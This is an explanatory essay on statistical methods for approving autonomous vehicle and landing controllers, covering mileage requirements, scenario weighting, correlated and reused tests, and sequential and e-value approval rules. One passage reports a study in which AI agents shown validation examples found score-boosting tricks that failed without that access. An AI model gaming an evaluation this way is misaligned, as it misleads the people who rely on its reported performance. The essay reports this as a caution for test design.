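Road deaths are far more common than catastrophic aircraft failures. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US rate is roughly one death per 4 million hours of driving. Even so, Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the US research organisation RAND, that developers could not demonstrate a death rate by test driving before release. They asked three questions, using 2013 figures for human drivers and 95% confidence throughout.

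| Miles required to... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

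A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances calculated for deaths.

The figure of 275 million miles comes from a success-run calculation, which divides 2.996 by the death rate per mile for human driving. It assumes the car kills nobody during the test, so Kalra and Paddock treat it as a lower bound. A car with a death rate 20% below the human one would have a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. The chance would be 22% for a car with half the human rate and 74% for a car with a tenth of it.

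The 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed for a different purpose, measuring a car's death rate to within 20%. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so this precision takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths. Kalra and Paddock divide 96 by the human death rate, which they assume the car matches. A safer car would have to drive further to reach 96 deaths. But an approval doesn't need this precision, because a rate known only roughly can still be clearly below the limit.

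Showing an improvement requires distinguishing between two similar rates. If H is the human rate and λ the car's, the required distance is λ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (H − λ)². The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, known as its power. For a 20% improvement, the distance is 11 billion miles. Omitting the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles, but a car that really was 20% better would then fail the test half the time. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

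This formula treats the human rate as known exactly. Kalra and Paddock say this makes their results optimistic, because the human rate is itself an estimate and changes over time. But the required distance falls quickly as the car's improvement over the human rate grows. A car with half the human death rate could demonstrate that it beats the human rate in about 1.8 billion miles, under a plan that allows up to 12 deaths.

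Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to estimate the rates of more frequent events. Over about 271 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes against an expected 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is 7.75, about 13% of the benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. By the RAND formula, 64 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. In both cases, though, the cars drove these miles in public service and over several software releases, so the figures describe the fleet's history better than they describe any single controller.

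### Does the RAND reasoning hold?

In December 2025, members of the mailing list where Koopman posted his warnings argued about the RAND study. Derek Jones, a software engineer, complained that it plugged numbers into basic formulas under simplistic assumptions. He objected mainly to the study's fleet of 100 cars. He called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

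Jones's arithmetic is right, and such a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini, Littlewood's co-author, answered that RAND had asked whether to allow a car onto the roads in large numbers, while Jones was describing a car already there. He compared this with airliners, where accident statistics show afterwards that most types were safe, but a regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the rare unsafe ones. Jones's fleet would also produce its evidence by exposing the public to risk. If its cars were three times as deadly as human drivers, about nine people would die in those five months.

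Koopman called the study dated and argued that each software update, perhaps every week, might invalidate the miles driven before it, as might any change in the roads and traffic. Les Chambers, another engineer on the list, went further, arguing that changing a single network parameter voids any claim based on safe operating hours. Taken literally, this would mean that even Jones's fleet could not gather enough miles between weekly updates. The fleet would drive about 12 million miles a week, and a week without a death would support an upper limit of 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate. Chambers's rule is surely too strict for a minor change, but a developer who wants to keep the earlier miles has to show that the change was minor.

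Peter Ladkin, who had started the discussion, thought that neither the questions nor the arithmetic were out of date. He was disappointed that the study cited neither of the 1993 papers, and he expected a Bayesian calculation to give similar answers. If the assessor starts with no preference among rates, as Littlewood and Strigini assumed, the answer is identical. After 275 million miles without a death, the probability that the true death rate is below the human rate is 95%.

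Strigini agreed with Koopman that the car and its surroundings never stay constant, although the calculation assumes they do. He defended the calculation as a check under the best possible conditions, in which every mile counts. A developer whose claim fails that check has no reason to expect it to pass when some of the miles don't count.

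## Making the tests represent real operation

The 59 clean landings support a reliability of 0.95 only if the testers draw the trials from the operational profile, no trial's outcome depends on another's, the controller stays the same throughout, and every outcome is judged correctly. The formula contains only the number of trials and the required reliability, so it gives 95% confidence even when all four conditions fail.

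### Miles and scenarios

If test cars drive the same streets at the same hours as the future service, they will meet each condition about as often as the service will. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, treat this mile-based testing as a case of random testing, in which testers draw a program's inputs at random from a probability distribution. The drawback of mile-based testing is that most miles are uneventful.

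In scenario-based testing, engineers choose which situations to test. They divide the design domain into kinds of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and set a range for each speed and distance. They then pick exact values from those ranges and run the resulting cases in a simulator, on a track or on the road. Software engineers call this partition testing because it splits all possible inputs into parts and tests each one.

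Zhao and colleagues measure both methods by the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the controller fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. To get it from scenario tests, an engineer multiplies the failure probability in each kind of scenario by that kind's share of real operation, and adds up the results. Suppose a robotaxi meets only three kinds of scenario, and engineers run 1,000 tests of each:

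| Kind of scenario | Share of real operation | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 94% | 1 | 0.00094 |
| Turning left across traffic | 5% | 10 | 0.00050 |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | 1% | 60 | 0.00060 |
| All | 100% | 71 in 3,000 | 0.00204 |

The raw failure rate is 2.4%, almost 12 times the weighted figure of 0.2%. The single failure while following another car contributes most to the weighted figure, which would have been 0.11% with no failures in that situation and 0.30% with two. So the engineers would improve the estimate most by running more car-following tests.

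*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes taking the shares from records of human driving. This is sensible, but the method also sets the risk of very easy cases to zero. If following a car counted as very easy, this would remove almost half the risk in the table. A learned controller may well fail in easy cases, for example by braking for no reason.

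Weighting can also make a controller look worse. Dong and colleagues trained a program to classify points in a square, divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated the error rate in each one. The unweighted average was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often points fell in it raised the average to 0.49%.

The weights work only if the tests within each kind of scenario are also typical of that kind. If engineers use an algorithm to find the hardest pedestrian cases, 60 failures in 1,000 tests is weak evidence of how often the controller fails with ordinary pedestrians. They can correct for this if they know how much more often each case appears in the tests than in real traffic.

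### Neither method always finds more faults

Zhao and colleagues also asked which method leaves a car safer after engineers repair the faults they find. In their simplest model, the controller has one fault, and a repair removes it without adding another. This is optimistic, since retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input.

Suppose engineers divide the design domain into ten kinds of scenario and can run only 1,000 tests. A fault affects one in 100 cases of one kind and no cases of the other kinds. The engineers could run 100 tests of each kind or draw all 1,000 from the operational profile.

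| Affected kind's share of real operation | Chance that 100 tests of each kind miss the fault | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% | 37% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |

Scenario-based testing does better when the affected kind of situation occurs less than one time in ten, which is the share of tests it receives. Wrongly choosing scenario tests raises the failure probability more than wrongly choosing random tests, because a fault in a common situation causes many more failures. In the top row, random tests leave an average failure probability of about 0.00009, compared with 0.00004 for scenario tests. In the bottom row, scenario tests leave 0.0015, compared with 0.00007 for random tests.

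If a fault can appear in every kind of scenario, as a general weakness in recognising objects might, scenario tests do better than random tests only if they trigger it more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better, and that scenario tests suit finding faults while random tests suit deciding on acceptance. A developer can sensibly use scenario tests during development and then rely mostly on random trials drawn from the operational profile for approval.

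### Checking the mix

Nobody knows the operational profile exactly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) describe each scenario by five factors: weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. Even two levels per factor give 32 combinations, and some of them will hardly appear in the available data. The researchers therefore estimate the real mix of scenarios as a range and compare it with the mix in the tests.

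One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The robotaxi tests above, with a third of the trials in each kind, have a distance of 0.61 from real operation.

Even a small distance between the test and operational mixes can allow many failures. If the distance is 0.05 and the controller always fails in the conditions that the tests lack, the real failure rate could exceed the tested rate by up to five percentage points. That is 50 times a limit of one failure in 1,000, so the assessor also has to know which conditions are missing.

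Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, train a classifier to tell whether a driving log came from the test or from the target conditions. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the two mixes of scenarios. If it is right 65% of the time, as it was on one set of artificial data, the mixes are at least 0.30 apart. When the difference is moderate, the method locates the groups of scenarios responsible and reweights them.

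Reweighting can't supply conditions that never occurred in the tests. When a group has no test logs, Lu and colleagues leave it out or use a small constant to keep the calculation stable. That is reasonable for comparing two software versions, but a safety assessor cares most about the groups with no logs.

Developers of learned controllers usually reserve part of their collected data for testing. Dong and colleagues point out that developers normally collect training data in a balanced way, with plenty of examples of every category. A random tenth of a balanced collection is also balanced, so it does not follow the operational profile.

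### Tests that are alike

Suppose a landing controller fails whenever there is a strong crosswind, which happens on one day in 20, so it fails one landing in 20. If the testers make each landing of the 59-landing test on a different day, and the weather is independent between days, the controller has only a 5% chance of passing. If they instead make ten landings a day for six days, they have only six independent trials, and the controller passes whenever none of those days has a strong crosswind, which happens 74% of the time.

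Testers rarely know everything their tests have in common. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what an assessor can claim while doubting that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on any test and the probability of failure on a test that follows a failed one. The tests are independent if the two are equal, and both failures and successes cluster if the second is higher.

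In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests were independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. An assessor who assigns a 0.35% probability to clustering can claim only that it is below one in ten.

A simplified version of their argument shows how such a small doubt can matter so much. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 trials. Before testing, the assessor assigns a 70% probability that the controller fails once in 100,000 trials and a 29.65% probability that it fails once in 10,000. The remaining 0.35% is the probability that the controller fails more often than that but passes every test because the tests are all so alike and so easy.

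| Trials without a failure | Probability that the controller is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 70,000 | 98.9% |
| 300,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

A good controller has only about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through a million realistic trials without a failure, while a controller facing only easy trials is certain to have a clean record. So the longer the clean run, the more it suggests that something is wrong with the tests, such as trials that are too easy or a judge who overlooks failures.

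The fall to 0.9% depends on the assumption that no controller can be much better than one failure in 100,000. Salako and Zhao find that if the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling. They consider a fault-free system plausible for simple nuclear protection, but not for the learned software in an autonomous vehicle. Even so, an assessor who can justify some belief that the controller is far better than the assumed limit would lose confidence more slowly.

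In the same model, a few isolated failures can eventually allow more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can produce a failure. To get similar reassurance without waiting for the candidate to fail, testers can put a deliberately weakened controller through the same programme. If it also passes, the programme is too easy. This checks only for the weakness they introduced, so they should try several different ones.

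Cars in a fleet also share causes of failure that no single-car test would reveal. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes a blackout on December 20, 2025 that cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them successfully. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that replies came late, cars held up traffic, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day. The 7,000 crossings look like excellent evidence when counted as separate trials, but they amount to only one trial of whether the fleet can handle a blackout, and that trial went badly.

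### Judging each outcome

A crash is usually obvious, but a near miss, a needless stop or a hard landing may not be. Suppose the judge, whether a person or a program, overlooks one failure in five at random. A controller that fails one landing in 20 would then appear to fail one in 25, and it would pass the 59-landing test 9% of the time instead of 5%. Running 74 landings would bring that back to about 5%. But if the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, such as damage to landing gear that nobody inspects, more landings will not reveal it.

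The risk is greatest when the method used to score the tests has the same weaknesses as the controller. In the experiment with the square, Dong and colleagues needed a correct answer for every cell, including cells that contained no data. They used the majority vote of the classifier under test, assuming that it did better than random guessing in every cell. If it was consistently wrong in one of those cells, its errors there would count as successes. The same could happen when a developer uses one neural network to score another trained on the same data.

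Some outcomes are hard to judge because the controller changed them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks each planned movement of a car and either allows it or intervenes. When the monitor allows a movement, an assessor can watch what happens next. When it intervenes and the car brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, so the judgment depends on how accurate the simulation is.

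In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raised two false alarms and missed two real dangers, so it was right 99.992% of the time. A monitor that missed four dangers and raised no false alarms would be just as accurate but twice as dangerous. If only 100 of the 50,000 decisions involved real danger, the first monitor missed 2% of them and the second missed 4%.

Salako and Muhammad show that a log without these labels, recording just "four failures", can lead to less cautious conclusions than a labelled one. In a separate calculation, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target. After about 900 billion decisions without a failure, the assessor is 95% confident of a slightly weaker claim, and then the monitor fails once. About 10 billion more correct decisions restore the 95% if the log does not record the type of failure, but the worst-case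 calculation requires about 10 trillion if it does.

Even a good monitor fails occasionally, so a failure of unknown type is not very surprising. But once the assessor knows that the failure was a missed danger, they have to consider that a good monitor's few errors might nearly all be false alarms, in which case the miss probably came from a bad monitor. If the assessor has no evidence that good monitors ever miss dangers, no number of correct decisions restores the lost confidence.

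Conservative Bayesian inference gives the worst conclusion consistent with the evidence the assessor enters, so leaving evidence out can weaken its protection against overconfidence. When failures are unlabelled, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible split between false alarms and missed dangers, and keep the lowest confidence. Four unlabelled failures require five calculations. When failures are this rare, it is usually easier to have somebody go back and label them.

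### Keeping some tests back

Tests that the developer used to train or choose a controller aren't evidence about it, even if the controller has since been frozen. A network may have memorized its training cases, and the version that did best on a set of tests probably did so partly by luck.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a controller that each fail one landing in 20, and gives each version its own 100 test landings. Each version fails five times on average, but there is a 92% chance that the best of the 20 fails no more than twice. The developer would then report a failure rate of 2% or less for a controller whose true rate is 5%. In another 100 landings, that controller would fail about five times.

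Machine learning researchers routinely make the mistake of using test data to choose training settings, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes how the developers of a gesture-recognition system for rescue drones kept the network weights with the highest test accuracy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list "independence of datasets" among the properties they take from ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety in road vehicles.

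*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites studies in which researchers reused public benchmarks for years with less harm than the worst-case theory predicts. That supports a more relaxed approach, but the result of a safety test may depend on two or three failures, and a developer who sees them can train the controller to pass exactly those cases. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes AI agents doing something similar. When the agents could see individual validation examples and were told to push the score up aggressively, they found tricks that stopped working without that access.

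A practical rule is to set aside the approval trials before training starts and give them to people who do not build the controller. Those people should split the data by whole days or places, because neighbouring miles of one trip are nearly identical, and a random split would put some in training and some in the test. Developers can use the remaining data as they like, including as a validation set for comparing versions. Once they have chosen and frozen one version, the people holding the approval trials run them on it.

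The custodians also have to set aside enough trials for repeated attempts. If they allow three attempts, each has to consist of 80 clean landings to keep the overall chance of a false approval below 5%, so they have to set aside 240 trials.

The custodians need fewer landings if they tell the developer only "pass" or "fail". If attempts end at the first pass, they can use the same 80 landings for all three attempts, because a developer who hears only "fail" doesn't learn which landings went wrong. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* develops this idea for AI systems that modify themselves, by limiting feedback to the decision and dividing the allowed error among all possible sequences of decisions. Reusing tests is riskier when developers receive detailed scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the extra test data needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially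 with the number of criteria scored, and a safety test may have several, such as separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

When the failure was a crash, withholding the details is hard to defend because the engineers need them to fix the problem. The custodians should then hand over the full record, move those trials into the development data and draw new ones for the next attempt. Miles that the car drives after the freeze are always new, because no developer could have trained on them. A fixed library of simulated scenarios is no longer a fresh test once developers start tuning against it.

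## Deciding to approve, reject or keep testing as results arrive

Approval trials finish one at a time, and the assessor usually sees each result as it arrives. Few people would want to pay for the rest of the test after four failures in the first 20 landings, and a developer whose controller has landed 50 times without failure will ask whether the last nine trials are necessary. Deciding before the test ends can save many trials, but each time the assessor checks whether there is enough evidence to approve, a bad controller gets another chance to pass.

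### Updating a belief after each landing

Bayesian assessors often describe their uncertainty about a success probability with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) is a curve over probabilities from zero to one that shifts towards one as a grows and towards zero as b grows. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the test produces S successes and F failures, the posterior is Beta(a + S, b + F). Starting from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), ten safe landings and no failures give a posterior of Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 11/12, or about 92%.

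The probability that the controller meets a required reliability R is the share of the posterior that lies above R. For a uniform prior and n trials, this is

P(reliability ≥ R) = 1 − P(at most F failures in n + 1 trials)

where each of the n + 1 trials fails with probability 1 − R. With no failures, the right-hand side is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. The success run's confidence level is 1 − Rⁿ, so the uniform prior counts as exactly one extra clean trial. An assessor who starts from it needs 58 clean landings, not 59, to be 95% sure that the reliability is at least 0.95. Littlewood and Wright show that the difference is always one trial, even when the test allows failures. To be 99% sure of a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, a Bayesian assessor needs 4,602 clean demands and a frequentist needs 4,603. With one failure, they need 6,635 and 6,636.

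The close match comes from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues discuss another popular choice, Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also treat as nearly free of information. For a failure rate per mile, it cuts the failure-free distance needed for 95% confidence from about 3/λ to 1.92/λ, where λ is the limit. A robotaxi developer aiming at San Francisco's rate of serious-injury crashes would need 4.9 million failure-free miles instead of 7.7 million. The reduction comes entirely from the extra weight this prior puts on rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend spreading the weight evenly until there is a generally accepted standard method for building engineering evidence into a prior.

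Once the assessor can compute this probability after every trial, they can approve the controller when the probability reaches an upper threshold, reject it when the probability falls to a lower one, and keep testing in between.

### Twelve landing controllers

Jiang and Yang tried such a rule on twelve checkpoints, or frozen versions, of their simulated landing controllers. Ten came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps using its latest attempts, and were saved every million simulated time steps up to 10 million. The other two came from soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored older attempts, and were saved after one and two million steps. Jiang and Yang stopped SAC training there because it was already close to its best performance.

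Each test landing started from a random altitude, speed and pitch, with random disturbances, sensor noise and actuator variation. The vehicle had to touch down within 0.20 of the target position, with a vertical speed of at most 0.15, a pitch angle within 0.10 of level and a horizontal speed within 0.15 of the desired one, all in the simulator's units. Both legs also had to register a contact of at least 0.50. A landing that missed any of these limits counted as a failure, whether it was slightly too fast or a crash.

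Jiang and Yang required a reliability of 0.95 and started from a uniform prior. They approved a controller when the probability that it met the requirement reached 0.95 and rejected it when that probability fell to 0.05. They made no decision before 30 landings and allowed at most 100. Without the minimum of 30, the rule would reject every controller before its first landing, because the probability under the uniform prior that a controller meets the requirement is already 0.05.

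| Controller | Safe landings | Probability that reliability is at least 0.95 | Landings before stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | under 0.0001 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO-3M | 82.1% | under 0.0001 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | under 0.0001 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | under 0.0001 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-6M | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
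| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Continue |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Continue |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

More training did not reliably make the PPO controllers safer. The version saved after 8 million steps landed safely less often than the one saved after 2 million.

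The formula above reproduces the probabilities. PPO-10M landed safely in 96 of 100 trials, so it failed four times. The chance of at most four failures in 101 trials that each fail 5% of the time is 0.427, so the probability for PPO-10M is 1 − 0.427 = 0.573. SAC-2M landed safely 99 times and failed once. The chance of at most one failure in 101 such trials is 0.0355, so the probability for SAC-2M is 1 − 0.0355 = 0.9645.

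PPO-10M narrowly met the requirement on its observed record. If it continued to land safely 95.7% of the time, the rule would need about 2,700 landings to approve it. A developer in that position would do better to improve the controller than to keep testing it.

### Checking the experiment

The reported figures don't quite fit a single test of each controller. A success rate of 95.7% is impossible in 100 landings, yet all twelve probabilities match those calculated from the nearest whole number of successes out of 100. SAC-2M's stopping point is harder to explain. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability first reaches 0.95 at landing 58 with no failures, at landing 92 with one, and at landing 123 with two, which is beyond the cap. A single run can therefore end in approval only at landing 58 or 92, but Jiang and Yang report 74. Averaging over several runs would produce such a number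 and would also explain the fractional success rates, but they do not say that they averaged.

The more important question for an approval rule is how often it approves bad controllers, which Jiang and Yang did not measure and name as future work. A controller with a failure rate of exactly one landing in 20 has a 5.1% chance of completing its first 58 landings without a failure. It also has a 2.7% chance of failing once in those 58 landings and then not again through landing 92, so its total chance of approval is 7.8%. If the assessor had instead waited for all 100 landings and applied the same threshold once, the chance would have been 3.7%.

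Testing many checkpoints also raises the chance of an undeserved approval. If all twelve had failed one landing in 20 on average, and their tests were independent, the rule would have had a 62% chance of approving at least one. Most of the actual checkpoints were much worse than that, so SAC-2M's approval is probably deserved.

The requirement also allows one unsafe landing in 20, which is far less strict than aviation practice. According to *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System* (Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel, 2016), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the probability of specific events, such as abnormal runway contact or excessive vertical loads on the landing gear. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* accepts separate evidence on vertical speed at touchdown and on sideways load, while Jiang and Yang combine everything into one pass-or-fail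 result. With a limit of one unsafe landing in a million, their rule would need about 3 million consecutive safe landings before it could first approve a controller.

### Why frequent checks let bad controllers through

Each time the assessor checks, a bad controller has a new chance to be in the middle of a lucky streak. If the assessor approves at the first lucky moment, later failures never count. Suppose the assessor uses the same rule without a cap, and the controller fails exactly one landing in 20:

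| Failures so far | Landing at which the assessor approves | Chance that the controller has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 92 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 123 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 152 | 11.0% |

If the assessor never rejected any controller, one exactly at the limit would be certain to pass eventually. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, describes this effect as the source of many common forms of p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant.

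*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) measured the effect of repeated checks in a system that automatically replaces a robot's policy when a new one seems better. It simulated 200,000 comparisons in which the new policy was no better than the old, with a check after every 100 attempts, up to 1,200. Using an ordinary significance test, the system promoted the new policy in 16.1% of comparisons, about three times the intended rate.

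Regulators face the same problem when a program fails its test and the developer repairs it. Repeating the original test would ignore the earlier failure, so Littlewood and Wright count all demands, including those before the repair. If the program fails on its 1,000th demand, the next test must run for 5,635 demands without a failure, about 1,000 more than the original 4,602. If it fails at the end of the original test, 2,033 are enough.

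This is stricter than starting again after an early failure, but more lenient after a late one. It also doesn't correct for repeated looks at the results. If the repairs changed nothing and the program's probability of failure per demand were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 2% chance of passing by the third test, twice the nominal 1%. Littlewood and Wright also leave out the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault, a serious omission for a retrained network.

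Bayesian statisticians can reply that the posterior does not depend on when the assessor stopped. Betschinske and colleagues call the question highly debated, but hold that stopping matters whenever the aim is to guarantee a maximum rate of false approvals. Both are right, but the posterior depends on what the assessor assumes about the controllers that reach the test. If they really were spread evenly over all success probabilities, as Jiang and Yang's rule assumes, at least 95% of those it approved would meet the requirement, however often the assessor checked the results. Suppose instead that out of every 100 controllers, 10 fail in 1% of landings and 90 fail in 6%. The rule would approve about eight of the good ones and between three and four of the bad ones, so almost a third of its approvals would be false. Developers usually tune controllers until they seem to pass before submitting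 them, so it is quite plausible that many fall just short of the requirement.

### Wald's test

A frequentist assessor can check the results after every trial if the decision thresholds account for the repeated checks. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents the classic method, the sequential probability ratio test. The assessor chooses an unacceptable failure probability and an acceptable one, then tracks how much more likely the results are under the acceptable one.

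Suppose a bad controller fails on 5% of landings and a good one on 1%. The assessor divides the probability of the results so far under the good controller by their probability under the bad one. This ratio starts at 1. Each safe landing multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. For a 5% risk of approving a bad controller and a 10% risk of rejecting a good one, the assessor approves when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and rejects when it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

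| Failures so far | Approve at landing | Reject if the latest failure came no later than landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 151 | 25 |
| 3 | 191 | 65 |

Each failure adds 40 landings to the number the controller needs for approval. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 96 landings on average for the good controller and 48 for the bad one. A fixed plan with similar risks needs 153 landings and allows three failures. ISO (2006) recommends sequential plans for high-quality products because they have the smallest average sample size among plans with similar statistical properties. In robotics, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that comparing policies sequentially saved 25% to 35% of simulations, or about 500 to 700 runs.

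A controller with a perfect record needs 71 landings to pass Wald's test here, but only 59 to pass a success run. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, Wald's test can have a shorter minimum test distance than a success run only if it rejects good systems more than about 92% of the time. Its advantage is that the assessor doesn't have to start again after a failure.

The savings also depend on how far apart the two named failure probabilities are. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates tests with a 5% risk of rejecting a good product and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. Testing a good product takes 81 trials on average when the probabilities are 1% and 5%, and 639 when they are 1% and 2%. In the second case, a product whose failure probability is about halfway between the two takes 925 on average.

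An assessor can also invalidate the test by choosing the wrong pair of "good" and "bad" failure rates. Betschinske and colleagues examine a proposal for driver-assistance systems that set the "good" rate at exactly the acceptable failure rate and the "bad" rate above it. This reduced the required test distance, but only because the test no longer limited the chance of approving a system slightly worse than acceptable. To keep that limit, neither rate may exceed the acceptable one.

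### Evidence that survives constant checking

Newer methods drop the fixed stopping plan. They use e-values, which here measure evidence against the hypothesis that the controller is bad. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

Testing can be treated as a series of bets against the controller being bad. The assessor starts with one pound and stakes part of their money on each landing being safe, at odds that would be fair if the controller failed at the limit of one landing in 20. If it does fail that often, the assessor can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of their total ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 5%. An assessor who approves at 20 pounds therefore has at most that chance of approving a controller at the limit, however often they check the results.

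Wald's ratio is already such a bet. For a controller that fails 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and for a worse controller it is below 1. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that this version is Wald's test without the rejection threshold. Approval at 20 takes 73 landings with no failures, 113 with one or 153 with two. A controller that fails once in 100 landings would need about 122 landings on average to be approved.

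The success run is the riskiest bet in this family. The assessor stakes all the money on every landing, so each safe landing multiplies it by 1/0.95 and a single failure leaves nothing. After 59 safe landings, the assessor has more than 20 pounds. With smaller stakes, the money grows more slowly, but some remains after a failure.

The size of the bet has to suit the controller. With the multipliers above, the assessor's money almost certainly dwindles in the long run if the controller fails more than about one landing in 40, even if it meets the requirement, so a controller like PPO-10M would probably never be approved. The assessor can change the bet before each landing, using all the results so far, or average several bets of different sizes. In the robot-policy simulations in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, two tests of this kind promoted an equally good policy less than 1% of the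 time. When the new policy was better by eight percentage points, one test detected the improvement in 61% of cases, after 920 attempts on average, and the other in 86%, after 700.

Brannath and Fischer show that e-value tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that clinical researchers have used for more than 30 years to change a trial partway through. Those designs aim to use the whole permitted error rate, which makes them more likely to detect a real effect. E-value tests usually leave some of it unused, but they let a developer continue an inconclusive test later by multiplying in new results, which helps if the budget runs out at landing 100 before a decision is reached.

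*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies the idea inside a running controller. A simulated robot drives through a maze with a filter that corrects any command likely to bring it too close to an obstacle. The filter needs a safety margin because its model of the robot is imperfect. The robot starts with a large margin known to be sufficient and tests at every step whether a smaller one would be enough.

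In their introductory example, the hypothesis is that the robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted at least 10% of the time. Each step without such an error multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 steps without an error, the evidence passes 20. A success-run test of the same claim would need only 29 such steps but would fail after a single error, whereas here one error adds only 13 steps.

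Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 trips through the maze in each of five settings. With their method, the estimated chance that the error would exceed the margin at the next step never went above the permitted 30%. Two existing methods, which control only the long-run average, exceeded that limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of trips, respectively. In one setting, the best version of their method reduced the average margin by 48% and shortened the average trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. Smaller margins also led to more violations of the filter's safety condition, which occurred at 7.4% of steps.

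These results concern margins rather than releases, but the method is attractive for approval testing because it does not require independent trials. Its conclusion is weaker, however. Trakas and colleagues explain that a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point during the test. Relying on it at the current step requires a further assumption about how fast the risk can rise.

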